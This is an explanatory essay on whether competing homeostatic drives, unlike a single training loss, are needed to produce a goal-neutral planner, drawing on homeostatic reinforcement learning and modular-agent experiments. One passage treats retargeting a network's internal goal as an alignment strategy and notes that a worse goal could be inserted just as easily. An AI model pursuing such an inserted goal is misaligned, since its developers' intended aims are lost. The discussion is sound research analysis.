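# Many homeostatic drives and a single training loss as sources of goals

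## The comparison between human drives and a training loss

People can usually work out how to do an unfamiliar job, such as planning a wedding, repairing a pump or drawing up a school timetable, even though evolution did not prepare them for these tasks in particular. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers treat this ability as a clue to what may happen inside large neural networks, the programs behind present-day chatbots. If humans have a general capacity to turn a goal into a plan, a network trained on enough different problems might acquire one too. An obvious objection is that human goals grow out of many evolved needs, whereas a network's training begins with a single numerical score. Biology, the mathematics of learning and experiments on trained networks all bear on whether that difference undermines the comparison.

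In *What's General-Purpose Search*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, johnswentworth (2022) illustrates the observation with the job of a man called Benito. Over a couple of years, Benito had to find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, build a prototype of an office, ship books abroad by Christmas and set a website's moderation policies. He did most of these things only once and, by johnswentworth's account, did them decently. Such problem-solving includes gathering information and carrying out a plan, but the part at issue is the search for a promising plan. johnswentworth argues from the human case that trained networks should tend to acquire a similar search process, chiefly because one general method takes up less of a network than many special ones.

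The dispute is about what can be called a *goal-neutral planner*, a process that takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for it, using the same mechanism each time.

### Drive, reward, loss and goal

An animal might be in a maze it knows well, with food at the western end and water at the eastern end. It needs both but cannot be in both places at once.

Hunger and thirst are *drives*, evolved sources of motivation whose strength changes with the state of the body or the situation. Thirst, for example, grows over hours without water and weakens after a long drink. The philosopher Kim Sterelny treats drives as signals that the body has departed from the balance it has to keep, an account that Spurrett (2015) sets out and criticises in *The Natural History of Desire*.

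A *reward* is a number that a learning system receives in response to what happens and learns to get more of. Models of animal learning use such a number to represent the effect of, say, a mouthful of water, though the animal's brain need not contain the number explicitly. In many of these models, the number is large for a very thirsty animal and close to zero for one that has just drunk its fill.

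A *training loss* is a number that measures how wrong a program's predictions are during training. Suppose an engineer builds a mechanical animal for the same maze and controls it with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. She records the turns that the living animal takes, has the network predict each turn, and computes the loss from its errors. The training procedure then shifts the weights, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the loss. Developers of language models do the same with text. The network assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Later they usually train the network further on reward, for example by giving a higher number to an answer that passes a test.

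Thirst affects an animal as it chooses where to go, whereas a training loss changes a network's weights during training. The network does not normally receive the loss as an input, so it has no direct measure of how well it is predicting.

Finally, a *goal* is an outcome that a system represents and selects actions to bring about. The thirsty animal walking east has the water as its goal. It will walk east even if someone has emptied the trough overnight, so a system can have a goal when no reward is coming. Steven Byrnes makes a similar distinction in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He imagines an agent whose desires attach to parts of its own model of the world, while the reward function is in the world itself. A "demon" keeps comparing the two and adjusts the desires when it finds a discrepancy. The demon has only simple rules of thumb, so desires and reward may not match.

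The animal might get from thirst to water in at least two ways. It might have a world model, in this case a map of the maze, and a planner that takes "water" as input and works out a route. Or it might have no map and rely on cached values, which are stored estimates of how good each turn is, with one set for when it is thirsty and another for when it is hungry. On an ordinary day, an observer could not tell these two animals apart. The difference would show if the maze turned cold and contained a warm nest that both animals had passed but never had reason to seek. The animal with the planner could head for the nest at once, while the animal with cached values would have no estimates for warmth and would have to learn the way by trial and error.

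### The argument against the inference

With these terms, the complaint about the comparison becomes an argument with five premises.

1. Human goals come from several drives, and the urgency of each drive changes.
2. The drives share one body, so common machinery must choose between them.
3. That machinery includes a planner that takes the current goal as input.
4. A network trained on one loss has one unchanging goal.
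5. Only competition between drives would produce such a planner.

The conclusion is that human planning is no evidence that trained networks have a goal-neutral planner.

In the maze, an animal that wants water in the morning and food at noon has a use for a planner that can find a route to either. A mechanical animal built to reach only the water could get by without one, making a fixed turn at each junction. The living animal has a planner because its goals change, so its having one is not enough reason to expect one in the mechanical animal.

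This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from several authors, who used them for other purposes and in some cases stated a part to dispute it.

In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues start from the fact that needs change in urgency, and try to explain how animals shift their preferences between kinds of reward as they become hungry or thirsty. Marvin Minsky had already made the point about the shared body in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He imagines an animal that has a separate specialist for each need, each with its own organs. The animal would end up with a dozen sets of heads, hands and feet, which would need a lot of food and get in one another's way, so in most animals the specialists share organs. Spurrett argues in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that a body whose limbs have several uses needs some way to schedule them, since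 a dog, for example, cannot walk and scratch at the same time.

Minsky also considers whether drives that share a body might share machinery for thinking. Each drive could keep its own memory, but then a thirsty animal would know only what it had learned when thirsty before. He finds this wasteful, because most goals draw on the same knowledge of the world. In the maze, for example, hunger and thirst would each need a map of the same corridors. He therefore asks whether a common, general-purpose memory would be better, but finds difficulties with that too. Beyond a shared map, premise 3 also requires a shared way of using it, whatever the animal wants.

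Sterelny, the author who comes closest to addressing that matter, separates drives from preferences, which are represented goals that an agent can reason its way towards. According to Spurrett, Sterelny claims that preferences let an agent settle a conflict of motives without simply acting on the strongest, manage with fewer motivational states, and cope with needs that are new in the history of its species. Sterelny thinks that humans and their close relatives have this ability, and perhaps a few other species. He thinks that simpler arrangements, such as a built-in ranking of the drives, are enough for much of the remaining behaviour of animals and a good deal of ours. He also asks what an animal gains by acting on a preference for drinks when the sensation of thirst could move it directly, a question that any defender of premise 3 has to answer.

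Premise 4, the single unchanging goal, resembles a picture of advanced AI that the blogger nostalgebraist describes in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) In this picture the system has many capacities, each directed at some subgoal, such as inferring what people are thinking. Around them is a "wrapper" with one final goal, which nothing inside the wrapper can change. nostalgebraist asks why anybody should assume that the final goal is fixed. Premise 4 adds the claim that this fixed goal comes from the training loss. Since a loss is not itself a goal, as the mechanical animal shows, this is a claim about what training does to a network and is not true by definition.

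Premise 5 has the least precedent in earlier work. The closest is in two essays by Beren Millidge, who co-wrote *Reward Bases*. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, he points out that cycles of hunger, eating and satiety keep changing what is worth doing, while a policy (a stored mapping from situations to actions) that an animal has learned for one set of rewards would not be expected to adapt as soon as the rewards change. He considers the answer that humans and other higher mammals handle these changes by planning, but rejects it as insufficient. *Orthogonality is expensive* makes what seems to be a complementary point. Keeping the goal, planner and world model separate makes a system flexible but requires a great deal of computation, so a system with only one task, or a few similar ones, does better to give up the flexibility. Together, the essays suggest that changing drives call for a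 planner that would be wasteful if the goal were constant. This is still some way short of the claim that only competing drives could produce a planner, and Millidge does not make that claim.

### Why the answer matters

The practical stake is whether someone could locate a network's goal and replace it separately from the network's skills.

For the animal that plans, the goal is one input to the planner. If "water" is replaced with "food", the animal's knowledge of the maze and its ability to find routes serve the new goal equally well. Giving a planner a new goal without retraining it is called *retargeting*. The animal with cached values may have no single input to replace. To make it seek the nest, someone would have to supply a new estimate for every turn at every junction, which amounts to teaching it the route from the beginning. Millidge describes the same contrast in machines. In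 a fully separated design, the world model predicts the consequences of actions, the reward function ranks those consequences, and the planner picks the plan with the best ones. An engineer can swap any of the three parts. In a network whose weights lead directly from situations to actions, behaviour learned for one reward function may be very bad for another.

For this reason johnswentworth counts retargeting among the possible strategies for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers would find the planner inside a trained network, find where its goal enters, and put a better goal there. This presupposes that such a place exists. If skill and goal are mixed together throughout the weights, the developers must fall back on further training, which may change both. The search has proved difficult in practice. *Trying to isolate objectives*,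 a forum post, recounts one attempt to find the structure that corresponds to the objective of a network trained on reward, and its author presents it as a record of flawed ideas and mistakes.

A goal-neutral planner would have both benefits and risks for safety. Anyone who could insert a better goal could also insert a worse one, and the network would pursue it just as skillfully. johnswentworth adds that a network that acquired general-purpose search might rapidly improve at many tasks at once, especially if it had already learned many widely useful methods.

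### Two readings of the fifth premise

Premise 5 is easy to confuse with a weaker-sounding neighbour. Someone might hold that competing drives are *sufficient* for a goal-neutral planner, so that wherever several drives compete for one body, such a planner arises. Or someone might hold that they are *necessary*, so that such a planner arises nowhere else. Let C stand for "several drives compete for one body" and P for "there is a goal-neutral planner". Then the claims are:

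- sufficient: if C, then P;
- necessary: if P, then C.

The word "only" in the premise makes C necessary for a goal-neutral planner. Premise 4 is meant to place the trained network outside C, since a system with one unchanging goal has no competing goals to arbitrate between. It follows that the network has no such planner if C is necessary. If C were merely sufficient, the network might still have acquired one in some other way.

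Sufficiency still does some work, because the conclusion of the argument is about evidence. Suppose that competing drives always produce a planner. Human beings would then have one whether or not training on a single loss can produce one too:

Pr(humans plan | one loss can produce a planner) = Pr(humans plan | one loss cannot) = 1.

An observation that is equally probable under two hypotheses is not evidence for either. On this reading, Benito's job is no evidence about whether networks contain a planner, and the other reasons for expecting one are unaffected. If competing drives only make a planner likely, the two probabilities can differ, and the human case may still be some evidence. It would be if the pressures that might build a planner in a network, such as the advantage of one compact method over many special ones, also acted on our ancestors.

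An animal with several drives, one body and no goal-neutral planner would refute the claim that competing drives are sufficient to produce such a planner. The maze animal with cached values would be an example if real animals are like it. To refute the claim that competing drives are necessary, one would need a goal-neutral planner in a system that never had them, and a network trained on a single objective is the natural place to look. Evolution could also produce such a planner for another reason. According to the review of *Efficient Cognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Armin Schulz argues that behaviour guided by representations, including representations of an organism's goals, is under certain conditions more cognitively efficient than behaviour driven by reflexes. An animal could represent a goal without having a planner that will take any goal. But if efficiency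 could also lead to such a planner, competition between drives would be only one of the ways it could arise.

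## How many drives combine into one reward

The first premise, that human goals come from several drives whose urgency changes, is hard to dispute for bodily needs. How much it supports the argument depends on whether an animal with many drives must differ from a system that learns from a single number. Work in physiology, psychology and learning theory suggests that the animal need not differ, since one fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and cold into one reward.

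### From need to reward

The idea starts from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps bodily variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, which the physiologist Walter Cannon discussed in a 1929 paper. The value that this regulation tends to restore is called the variable's *set-point*. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that reward comes largely from reducing drives: food rewards a hungry animal because it meets a need. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) recounts that this became the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s and then met serious objections. Animals eat and drink before they lack anything. Money motivates people, although it reduces no bodily need by itself. Food injected into a vein meets a need, yet animals do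 not find it rewarding. An earlier Keramati and Gutkin paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, cites evidence that rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk that went straight into the stomach.

They kept Hull's definition of reward and combined it with reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system learns from reward which actions to take. An animal can learn to value money, or a light that signals food, because these predict a later fall in need. It also judges a mouthful by its taste, without waiting for digestion, so it places no value on milk that bypasses the tongue.

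Suppose an animal has several regulated variables. Let hᵢ be the current level of variable i, sᵢ its set-point, and H the whole list of levels. The total drive is

D(H) = ( Σᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

That is, take the gap between each level and its set-point, raise every gap to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. Keramati and Gutkin simply call D "the drive", but it combines all the needs, and hunger and thirst are its ingredients. The reward for an outcome is the fall in D that it brings about:

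reward = D(before) − D(after)

When n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line distance from the set-point. An animal with no other need would then gain the same from a bite whether it was starving or slightly hungry. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and m larger than 1, so that a bite reduces D more when the animal is further from its set-point.

For example, the animal in the maze might have set-points of 5 for both food and water, with n = 4 and m = 2. At a food level of 1 and a water level of 3, the gaps are 4 and 2, and D is √(256 + 16), or about 16.49. One unit of food reduces the first gap to 3 and D to √(81 + 16), or about 9.85, for a reward of 6.64. One unit of water would have reduced D only to 16.03. The same calculation at other levels gives the following rewards.

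| Food level, water level | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 6.64 | 0.46 |
| 4, 1 | 0.03 | 6.98 |
| 4, 5 | 1.00 | −0.41 |
| 5, 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the first row the animal should go west for food, and in the second it should go east for water. A simple ranking of needs would miss the difference between the second and third rows. The animal is equally hungry in both, but food is worth about thirty times as much when the animal is not thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with experiments in which one need suppresses interest in another, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

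The formula also makes the animal cautious. At a food level of 1, with no thirst, a certain gain of two units earns a reward of 12, while an even chance of four units or none earns 16 half the time, or 8 on average. All these effects match what experimenters have seen in animals, but Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of n and m to produce that match, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. One of the model's predictions that could fail is that too large a portion should be worth less than a moderate one, because it overshoots the set-point. Models that multiply the portion by the degree of deprivation imply that more is always better.

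### Why the future has to count for less

An animal that maximises this reward might seem bound to keep its body in balance. Keramati and Gutkin prove that it does, provided that it *discounts*, meaning that it gives less weight to a reward the later it comes. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If the total drive starts at D₀ and passes through D₁, D₂ and so on until it reaches zero at the set-point, the discounted rewards add up to

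(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, its starting point. The second bracket, which is multiplied by a positive number, is the discounted sum of the animal's deviations from the set-point. So a behaviour maximises the left side if and only if it minimises this sum.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the second term is zero, so every path from the same start to the set-point yields a total reward of D₀, however dangerous the states in between. Suppose the total drive starts at 4, and the animal can either remove it at once or first let it rise to 8. The direct path yields 4, and the detour yields −4 and then 8, which also totals 4. If γ is 0.9, the later gain shrinks to 7.2 and the detour yields only 3.2, so the animal has a reason to avoid it.

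Looking ahead also explains behaviour that was hard to explain with Hull's theory. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature faded. On the ninth day, the rats received the cue without ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward learned to do the same, because it lost less reward by warming up early than by cooling down later.

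In the original model, the levels in the body change only when the agent acts, so an agent that has reached the set-point can stop for good. To correct this, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the levels drift, as they do in a living body, and moved the theory to continuous time. They found that the equivalence still held. In a later simulation by Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, an agent that tired as it moved learned to keep itself supplied with two resources in different parts of a square.

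### One reward and many goals

Many drives are therefore compatible with one reward, and the first premise can be true of a system that learns from a single number. Part of the apparent conflict comes from the word "goal". *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that writers on reinforcement learning use it both for maximising total reward and for accomplishments such as getting to the refrigerator. The maze animal has one goal all its life in the first sense, but its goal changes between breakfast and noon in the second, which is the sense that matters for a planner.

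For this to work, the animal has to sense its own levels. In their earlier paper, Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the state of the body as part of the animal's situation, alongside its place in the maze. This can greatly increase the number of estimates the animal has to store. If food and water each take one of six levels, there are 36 states of the body, and an animal that stores estimates for 20 junctions now needs them for 720 situations. With more needs and finer levels, they warn, learning this way becomes practically impossible unless the learner exploits the structure of the problem. They do not conclude that every animal must plan, and stored estimates could still suffice for an animal with few needs in a small world.

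The example also weakens the fourth premise, that one training loss produces one unchanging goal. A fixed formula can favour different outcomes at different times if part of the learner's input changes the way hunger does. But a training loss is not a reward, and the example doesn't show what a network trained on a loss would pursue.

### Curiosity, company and status

The theory is most secure for variables such as body temperature, where a deviation in either direction does harm. Many human motives look different. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and they name social rewards and novelty as a challenge for the future.

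Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) are more hopeful. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* proposes extending the theory to social life and money. The evidence is better for social life. The review cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues of a circuit in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps to regulate hunger and temperature, and takes the findings to suggest that the brain maintains a stable balance of social contact. If so, isolation would act like hunger, and a person could have enough company. For money, the review draws on Juechems and Summerfield's proposal that people set themselves financial targets which act as set-points. But a person can raise a financial target after reaching it, whereas nobody can decide to need a body temperature of 45 degrees. Yoshida and colleagues do allow for set-points that move, but the more freely set-points can move, the less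 the theory rules out.

Neither the 2014 paper nor the review identifies a set-point for curiosity or status. In machine learning, designers often imitate curiosity by rewarding a program for reaching unexplored states or for errors in its predictions. Yoshida and colleagues treat such rewards as a complement to homeostatic ones, not as an example of them. A new state stops earning a reward once it is familiar, but the program's drive to find new states need not weaken. A person's curiosity may work similarly, since an answer can settle one question without reducing their interest in questions. Status also depends on other people, so someone's standing can fall while they do nothing, and it is unclear what having too much status would mean.

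A *bounded* drive has a level at which more is worth nothing, while for an *unbounded* drive more is always worth something. An unbounded drive fits easily into a single reward. Suppose the maze animal also earns 0.5 for every step up in its group's ranking. At levels of 1 and 3, a unit of food is worth 6.64, so the animal will eat. At levels of 4 and 4, it is worth only 0.41, so the animal will compete for rank instead. Adding this drive changes the interpretation of the theorem, because maximising reward no longer amounts to keeping the body stable and the animal always has more to gain.

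Observing behaviour may not be enough to tell the two apart. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for each portion, whatever the animal's need. For one variable and a squared gap, they show that this is equivalent to raising the set-point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the portion. With portions of one unit and a bonus of 2, the maze animal would eat up to a level of 6 instead of 5 and then stop. An observer might conclude that it had a higher set-point for food, when in fact its liking never faded and it stopped because the loss from overshooting its set-point would have outweighed the bonus. A person who stops seeking status might have had enough of it, or might still want more but find that the next promotion would mean losing too much sleep.

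The first premise depends little on whether curiosity and status have set-points. Either way, they can add to the number of human drives and vary in urgency as other needs become more or less pressing.

### What one number cannot express

That many drives *can* share one reward does not mean that every combination of aims can. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied this under the name of the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. ("Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probability.) Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for this to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, which may be uncertain, and give five conditions:

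1. Completeness: of any two prospects, one is preferred or the two are equally good.
2. Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
3. Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not reverse the preference between them.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

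A goal is equivalent to maximising some *Markov* reward (one that depends only on the latest experience) if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

Strict priorities violate the fourth condition. Suppose an animal always puts water first and uses food only to decide between options that provide equal water. It prefers a unit of water to a unit of food, and a unit of food to nothing. Now suppose it can choose between a certain unit of food and a gamble that yields either a unit of water or nothing. If the gamble has any chance of water, however small, the animal prefers the gamble. If it has none, the animal prefers the food. No gamble is exactly as good as the food. Weights can't capture strict priority either. If a unit of water counts a thousand times as much as a unit of food, 1,001 units of food still outweigh it.

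Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider an agent with several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by the expected total they earn of each reward. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of all policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. It can't reproduce strict priorities, except in degenerate cases, or a ranking by the worst-served need or by how many needs reach a threshold. A single reward can, however, always make one particular policy come out best if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learning seldom finds the best policy, so a reward should also guide the choice among imperfect ones.

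Keramati and Gutkin's formula uses powers and roots, so it is not a weighted sum of food and water. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the theorem covers rules applied to expected totals, while the formula applies to the levels in the body at each moment, which are part of the animal's state. Suppose an animal tosses a coin each morning and gets either ten units of food and no water, or ten units of water and no food. It averages five of each, so a rule that scores only the lower average would rate this the same as getting five of each every day. But each day the animal goes without something it needs, and the drive formula would include that deficit.

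Adding to the state also removes some other obstacles. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of tasks that no Markov reward can capture in a given environment. One of them, in terms of the maze, is to turn left at one of two successive junctions and right at the other. For both left-then-right and right-then-left to be best, left and right must be equally good at each junction, which makes left-then-left just as good. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth condition and note that a richer state can resolve it. An animal that remembers its first turn can be rewarded for turning the other way next.

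Limits that the body must not cross are a harder case. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that a fixed drive function collapses many drives into one number. They argue that the problem is the form of a drive, because bodily variables have lethal limits, which make a drive more a requirement to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an animal wants as much food as possible at a risk of death of no more than 5 per cent. A short trip brings 4 units at a risk of 2 per cent, and a long trip brings 10 units at 8 per cent, so the animal must prefer the short trip. Now suppose it first tosses a coin and stays safely at home on heads. The long trip then averages 5 units at 4 per cent and the short one 2 units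 at 1 per cent, so the animal prefers the long trip, which violates the independence axiom. Its best plan is to choose between the two trips by tossing a coin, which averages 7 units at exactly 5 per cent. No single reward can make this coin toss better than both trips, because the expected reward of the toss is the average of the expected rewards of the two trips.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to animals only if they treat risk in this way. An animal that counted death as a very large but finite loss would trade food against danger at a fixed rate, and one number would be enough. Hamidi and Deacon do not show which way animals treat risk. A smooth drive formula, however, does not guarantee that an animal will stay within its limits. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that began 30 units from the set-point. On average they settled at the set-point, but the largest deviation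 any of them reached was 61, so at least one would have died if the lethal limit had been 50.

Goals might also fail the first condition, completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that writing a goal as a reward rules out values that cannot be compared. For example, a person may have no view at all on how much justice is worth a given amount of mercy, which is different from being equally happy with an apple or a banana. Hamidi and Deacon find such incomparability in evolution, since no single scale ranks grass against grasshoppers. That seems right about species, but it does not follow that a single grasshopper's needs are incomparable.

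Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies as the acceptable ones, apart from degenerate cases. So an animal that kept its needs separate could in principle have goals that an animal with a single reward could not. Hamidi and Deacon also cite simulations by Dulberg and colleagues in which agents with a separate learner for each need did better in complex, changing environments than agents with one learner for everything. These simulations are evidence about how well such agents learn, and the advantage could exist even where a single reward expresses the goal perfectly.

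## How drives with one body settle conflicts

Something has to determine whether the animal in the maze goes west or east. To that extent, we can accept the second premise, that drives sharing a body need common machinery to choose between them. *Arbitration* is the process that decides which drive or goal controls behaviour when several conflict. The argument against comparing people with networks depends on arbitration being demanding, because its third premise is that the common machinery includes a planner. How demanding arbitration is depends partly on at what point between need and movement it happens.

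An animal can settle conflicts between its needs at three points. It can combine the needs when it computes reward, so that the reward for a mouthful of food is a single number that already accounts for thirst, and one learner stores one estimate for each turn. It can instead keep a separate reward and learner for each need, and combine the learners' estimates when it compares the available turns. Or each learner can propose its own turn, and the conflict lasts until the animal chooses an action.

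Researchers who simulate animals have a standard exercise for comparing ways of settling conflicts between drives, in which an agent has to keep two internal variables, such as energy and social contact, within safe limits. *The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents* calls this the "Two-Resource Problem". Some solutions have no separate part that chooses what to do. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* points out that behaviour can emerge from competition between parallel channels that run from sensors to muscles.

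### One signal for everything

Steven Byrnes favours combining needs in the reward. Someone deciding whether to sit on the couch or go to the gym can only do one, so their brain must weigh the considerations against each other. A single reward signal does this, and Byrnes says he has not heard of any other solution that makes sense to him. He suspects even a bacterium might work this way. Some bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a new direction. A bacterium that combined food, toxins and temperature into one measure of how well it was doing could tumble less often while that measure was rising. Byrnes calls this speculation and says he doesn't know much about bacteria.

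One might expect the strongest drive to monopolise an agent with a single reward. Byrnes's answer is to give each drive diminishing returns, for example with the reward

log(eating) + log(social status)

Suppose the agent has ten hours to divide between eating and seeking status, and each hour adds one unit of whichever it chooses. If the reward were the plain sum of the two amounts, every division would give 10, and a slight preference for eating would make the agent eat for all ten hours. If the reward is the sum of their logarithms, five hours on each gives about 3.22, while nine hours on one and one on the other gives only about 2.20. Doubling the weight on eating would then raise its best share from half the time to two thirds, leaving one third for status.

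The couch and gym example, though, supports a weaker claim than Byrnes's conclusion. It shows that a person must finish weighing comfort against health before moving, but the two could have separate rewards and separate learners until then.

### Four learners in one body

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built and compared agents of both kinds. The agents lived on a small grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. An agent started in the centre and could move one square at a time in four directions. It saw resources only on its own square and the eight around it, and it sensed four internal levels, one for each resource. Every level began at 0.5 and had a set-point of 5. Moving to a square containing a resource raised the matching level, and all four levels fell by 0.004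 at each step. The resources never ran out, but an agent that settled in one corner would let its other three levels decline. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

One kind of agent had a single deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the discounted future reward from each available action. Its reward was the fall in total drive, calculated with Keramati and Gutkin's formula and the same exponents as in the maze example (n = 4, m = 2). The other kind, the modular agent, had four smaller Q-networks, each rewarded only for bringing one level closer to its set-point. All four received the same information about the grid and the body as the single network. The modular agent added up the four estimates for each possible move and normally made the move with the highest total. Both kinds of agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Dulberg and colleagues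 chose the discount factor that suited the single network best and used it for both.

A learner that always does what currently looks best may never discover something better, so designers usually make it act randomly at first. Dulberg and colleagues varied how long the agents took to go from entirely random moves to 1 per cent random moves, from a single step up to 10,000 steps. The single network did better when this period was longer. The modular agent hardly depended on it, and even with a single step, it did at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one drive provides exploration for the others. When thirst controls the agent's moves, the agent visits parts of the grid that the food learner would not have chosen, and the food learner finds out what is there.

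In another experiment, they fixed one internal level at 20 from step 15,000, halfway through the agents' lives. This was a value new to every network. The agents could not change this level, so the best response was to ignore it and regulate the other three. The modular agent did so with little trouble. In the single-network agent, the other three levels went out of balance and did not clearly recover.

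Some of this difference may come from the drive formula and not from the number of networks. A level of 20 is 15 away from the set-point, and in the combined formula such a large gap swamps the others. Take an agent with one other level 2 units below its set-point and the remaining two at theirs. Normally, one unit of the missing resource would earn a reward of √16 − √1 = 3. With the fixed level included, the same unit earns

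√(15⁴ + 16) − √(15⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.03

If the single network's reward still counted the fixed level, as the formula implies, meeting any other need now brought almost no reward. A single network rewarded for the plain sum of four separate drives would have avoided this problem, but Dulberg and colleagues do not report testing one. The modular agent still deserves some credit, since all its networks received the strange value as an input and the three serving the other needs still worked.

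*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the comparison to a wider range of environments. The modular agents again explored without outside help. They also coped with changing worlds and kept their bodies in balance as the number of needs grew. The article attributes the last two results partly to exploration and partly to a more compact representation of the problem. The maze illustrates the possible reduction. The single learner there faced 720 situations. A food learner that can ignore thirst has only 120 (six levels of food at each of 20 junctions), and so does a water learner that can ignore hunger, for a total of 240. Adding a third need with six levels would raise the figures to 4,320 for the single learner and 360 for the separate learners combined.

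These agents have competing drives and one body, but no built-in planner, because they have no explicit model of the grid and no procedure for searching possible routes. Their networks turn what they sense directly into estimated values, which makes them elaborate versions of the maze animal with cached values. The shared machinery that arbitrates between the drives only adds four numbers. So, at least in a simulated world this simple, drives can compete for one body without producing a goal-neutral planner, and the second premise can be true of a creature while the third is false.

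The 2022 experiments hardly test what such a planner would be good for. Dulberg and colleagues did not give a trained agent a fifth need, or ask it to reach a square it had never had a reason to visit. They also did not compare their agents with one that could plan, or look inside the networks for signs that planning had developed on its own.

### When every learner expects to be in charge

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, identified a flaw in adding up estimates. In their design, each subagent learns from its own reward and estimates the value of every possible action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum. They found that the agent as a whole behaves optimally if the subagents learn by a method called Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning, the method behind Q-networks.

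A Q-learner values an action at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that could follow, while a Sarsa learner uses the value of the action the agent takes next. Assuming that the best action will follow does no harm when a learner controls the body alone, because it is free to take that action. When learners share a body, one serving another need may choose the next action instead.

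Suppose the maze animal stands at a junction with food one step west and water one step east, and has time to reach only one. Each is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning gives the following estimates.

| | Go west | Wait | Go east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food learner | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Water learner | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

The food learner's estimate for waiting is only slightly lower than its estimate for going west, because it is calculated as if the animal will go west on the next step. The water learner's is calculated as if the animal will go east. The animal therefore waits, and since nothing has changed at the next step, it waits again. It would stay there until one outcome was worth more than nine times as much as the other. With Sarsa, the estimates for waiting reflect what the animal goes on to do. It can go only one way, so they total at most 0.9,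 and the animal sets off.

Sarsa works because the total reward is the sum of the separate rewards. Its expected value is therefore the sum of their expected values, provided that all the estimates refer to the same future behaviour. However, a food learner trained this way learns how much food to expect given how often thirst will interrupt. If thirst becomes more influential, the food learner's estimates go out of date, even though the food has not moved.

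Dulberg and colleagues used ordinary Q-learning, so each of their networks made the faulty assumption, but the modular agent still did well. Their discount factor of 0.5 may have helped. In the two-need example, a discount factor of 0.5 would make waiting and going equally valuable when food and water were worth the same, and the animal would move if one were worth more than the other.

In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) settled conflicts between drives only when an action had to be chosen. He simulated a house robot that had to pick up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to a plug to recharge. Each of the robot's learners proposed an action and gave it a weight, and the robot carried out the action with the highest weight. In his W-learning method, a learner's weight is the gain it predicted from its own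 action minus the gain it actually received when the robot carried out another learner's action. The robot therefore carries out the action of the learner that would lose most if another action were chosen.

In one of Humphrys's examples, one learner expects a reward of 1.1 from one action and 1 from another, while a second learner expects 0 and 0.9 from the same two actions. If each bids the most it could receive, the first learner wins and receives 1.1, and the second gets nothing. Under W-learning, each bids what it would lose if the other learner chose the action. The second then wins with a bid of 0.9 against 0.1, and the two receive 1.9 between them.

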